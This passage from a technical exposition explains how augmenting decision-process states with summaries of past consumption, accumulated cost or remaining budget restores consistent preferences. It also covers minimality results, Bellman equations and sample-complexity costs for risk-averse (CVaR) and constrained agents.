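The third condition ensures that the agent can update the summary. Suppose the agent gives no weight to a storm when planning. It might then evaluate every plan the same way after two different histories, even though a storm would make it cautious after only one of them. If we merged these histories, the merged state would not determine the agent's preferences after a storm. In Pitis's setting, the third condition follows from independence and dynamic consistency for states that can occur, but Haskell's weaker form of dynamic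 consistency allows the agent to ignore a state when planning.

In a simple case, the agent's enjoyment depends on how far consumption exceeds a habit level, which moves halfway towards actual consumption at each step. From the same starting level, consuming 10 and then 4 leads to the same habit level as consuming 4 and then 7. If nothing else about the past matters, the two histories are equivalent, and adding the habit level to the state is enough to restore stationary preferences.

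Haskell proves that this state is minimal in the following sense. If the agent can update another summary and use it to calculate the same utilities, then there is exactly one way to map that summary's reachable values to preference-augmented states while preserving both the updates and the utilities. For example, a summary with the habit level and the last amount consumed would also work, but the map would discard the last amount consumed. The result concerns only what the state adds to the original description, so it does not merge two original states, even if the agent has the same preferences in both.

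Minimality also depends on the chosen utilities, because the second condition requires equal evaluations and not just equal rankings. Suppose the agent has utility u(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for total consumption and evaluates a plan by how much it adds to the utility of past consumption. Past consumption only rescales these values, as we saw earlier, so the agent would make the same choices after two histories that differ only in past consumption. Pitis's condition would therefore merge the histories, while Haskell's separates them because the values differ. If the agent instead evaluated plans by their certainty equivalents, past consumption would not affect the evaluation, and Haskell's condition would merge the histories too.

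A version of the Bellman equation holds for the enlarged state if the available consumption levels depend only on that state and meet some continuity conditions. A policy that attains the maximum in this equation is optimal among all history-dependent policies. However, the state may need to include facts that don't affect preferences. For example, a borrower's credit limit might depend on missed payments even if the borrower's tastes do not.

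The theory covers only finite horizons. Haskell defines equivalence by starting from complete histories and working backwards, which is impossible without a last date. Each date also has its own set of states, so the date is implicitly part of the state. Haskell names infinite-horizon models with limited memory as a possible extension.

### The cost of a larger state

A summary reduces the number of states more when more histories share the same value. Without discounting, the machine's total reward after ten steps is a whole number between −50 and 100, so there are at most 151 totals. Combining them with Good and Worn gives at most 302 states, compared with up to two million histories. With discounting, different reward sequences rarely have exactly the same total, so the number of states can again grow exponentially unless the modeller rounds the totals.

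More states need not require more data. Chávez and Li consider an agent that does not know the transition probabilities but can draw samples of the next state for any state and action. The accumulated cost follows a known rule and does not affect those probabilities, so each sample is informative about every possible accumulated cost. To come within ε of the optimum over T steps, the number of samples grows at most in proportion to

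|S||A|T⁴L²/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, where L limits how steeply the utility function can change. The number of possible accumulated costs does not appear. But risk aversion has a price of its own. For the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, L is 20, so this bound is 400 times as large as for an ordinary expected total. The agent also still has to compute a policy for all the accumulated costs that can occur.

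According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), the usual enlarged problem for CVaR can also be hard to learn because it gives the agent sparse rewards. Its convergence guarantees apply only to a narrow class of unbounded functions. For bounded functions, which are more practical, the Bellman equation has a solution that contains no information about which actions are good. Researchers often resort to capping rewards or gradually changing the level of risk aversion during training. Chávez and Li make the rewards less sparse by rewarding each step with the change in utility.

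### Choosing the right summary

One method for CVaR used a plausible summary of the past, the current risk level (the fraction of worst outcomes that the agent averages), in place of accumulated cost. Chávez and Li report that researchers later found the method's equations valid only for evaluating a given policy, so the method does not reliably find the best one.

With a limit on expected cost, the budget added to the state also has to be defined carefully. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), which studies such limits when the transition probabilities are uncertain, adds the available budget to the state and assumes that it takes finitely many values to keep computation manageable. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.5, the best plan took the risky action in A and the safe one in B. The agent has incurred no cost when it reaches B, so if its state recorded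 only past costs, it would appear to have 0.5 left and would take the risk half the time. To follow the original plan, the agent has to record the allowance that the plan assigned to each state, which is 1 in A and 0 in B.

Pitis's construction avoids such mistakes in principle, but the modeller must already know how the agent ranks all continuations after every history. Alternatively, the agent can learn what to remember. Pitis's example is DRQN, a version of the Atari-playing program DQN with a recurrent connection that carries information from one step to the next. Training can shape what such a network stores, but only in response to the rewards it receives. If those rewards never penalised a second repair, nothing in training would favour storing a record of the first.
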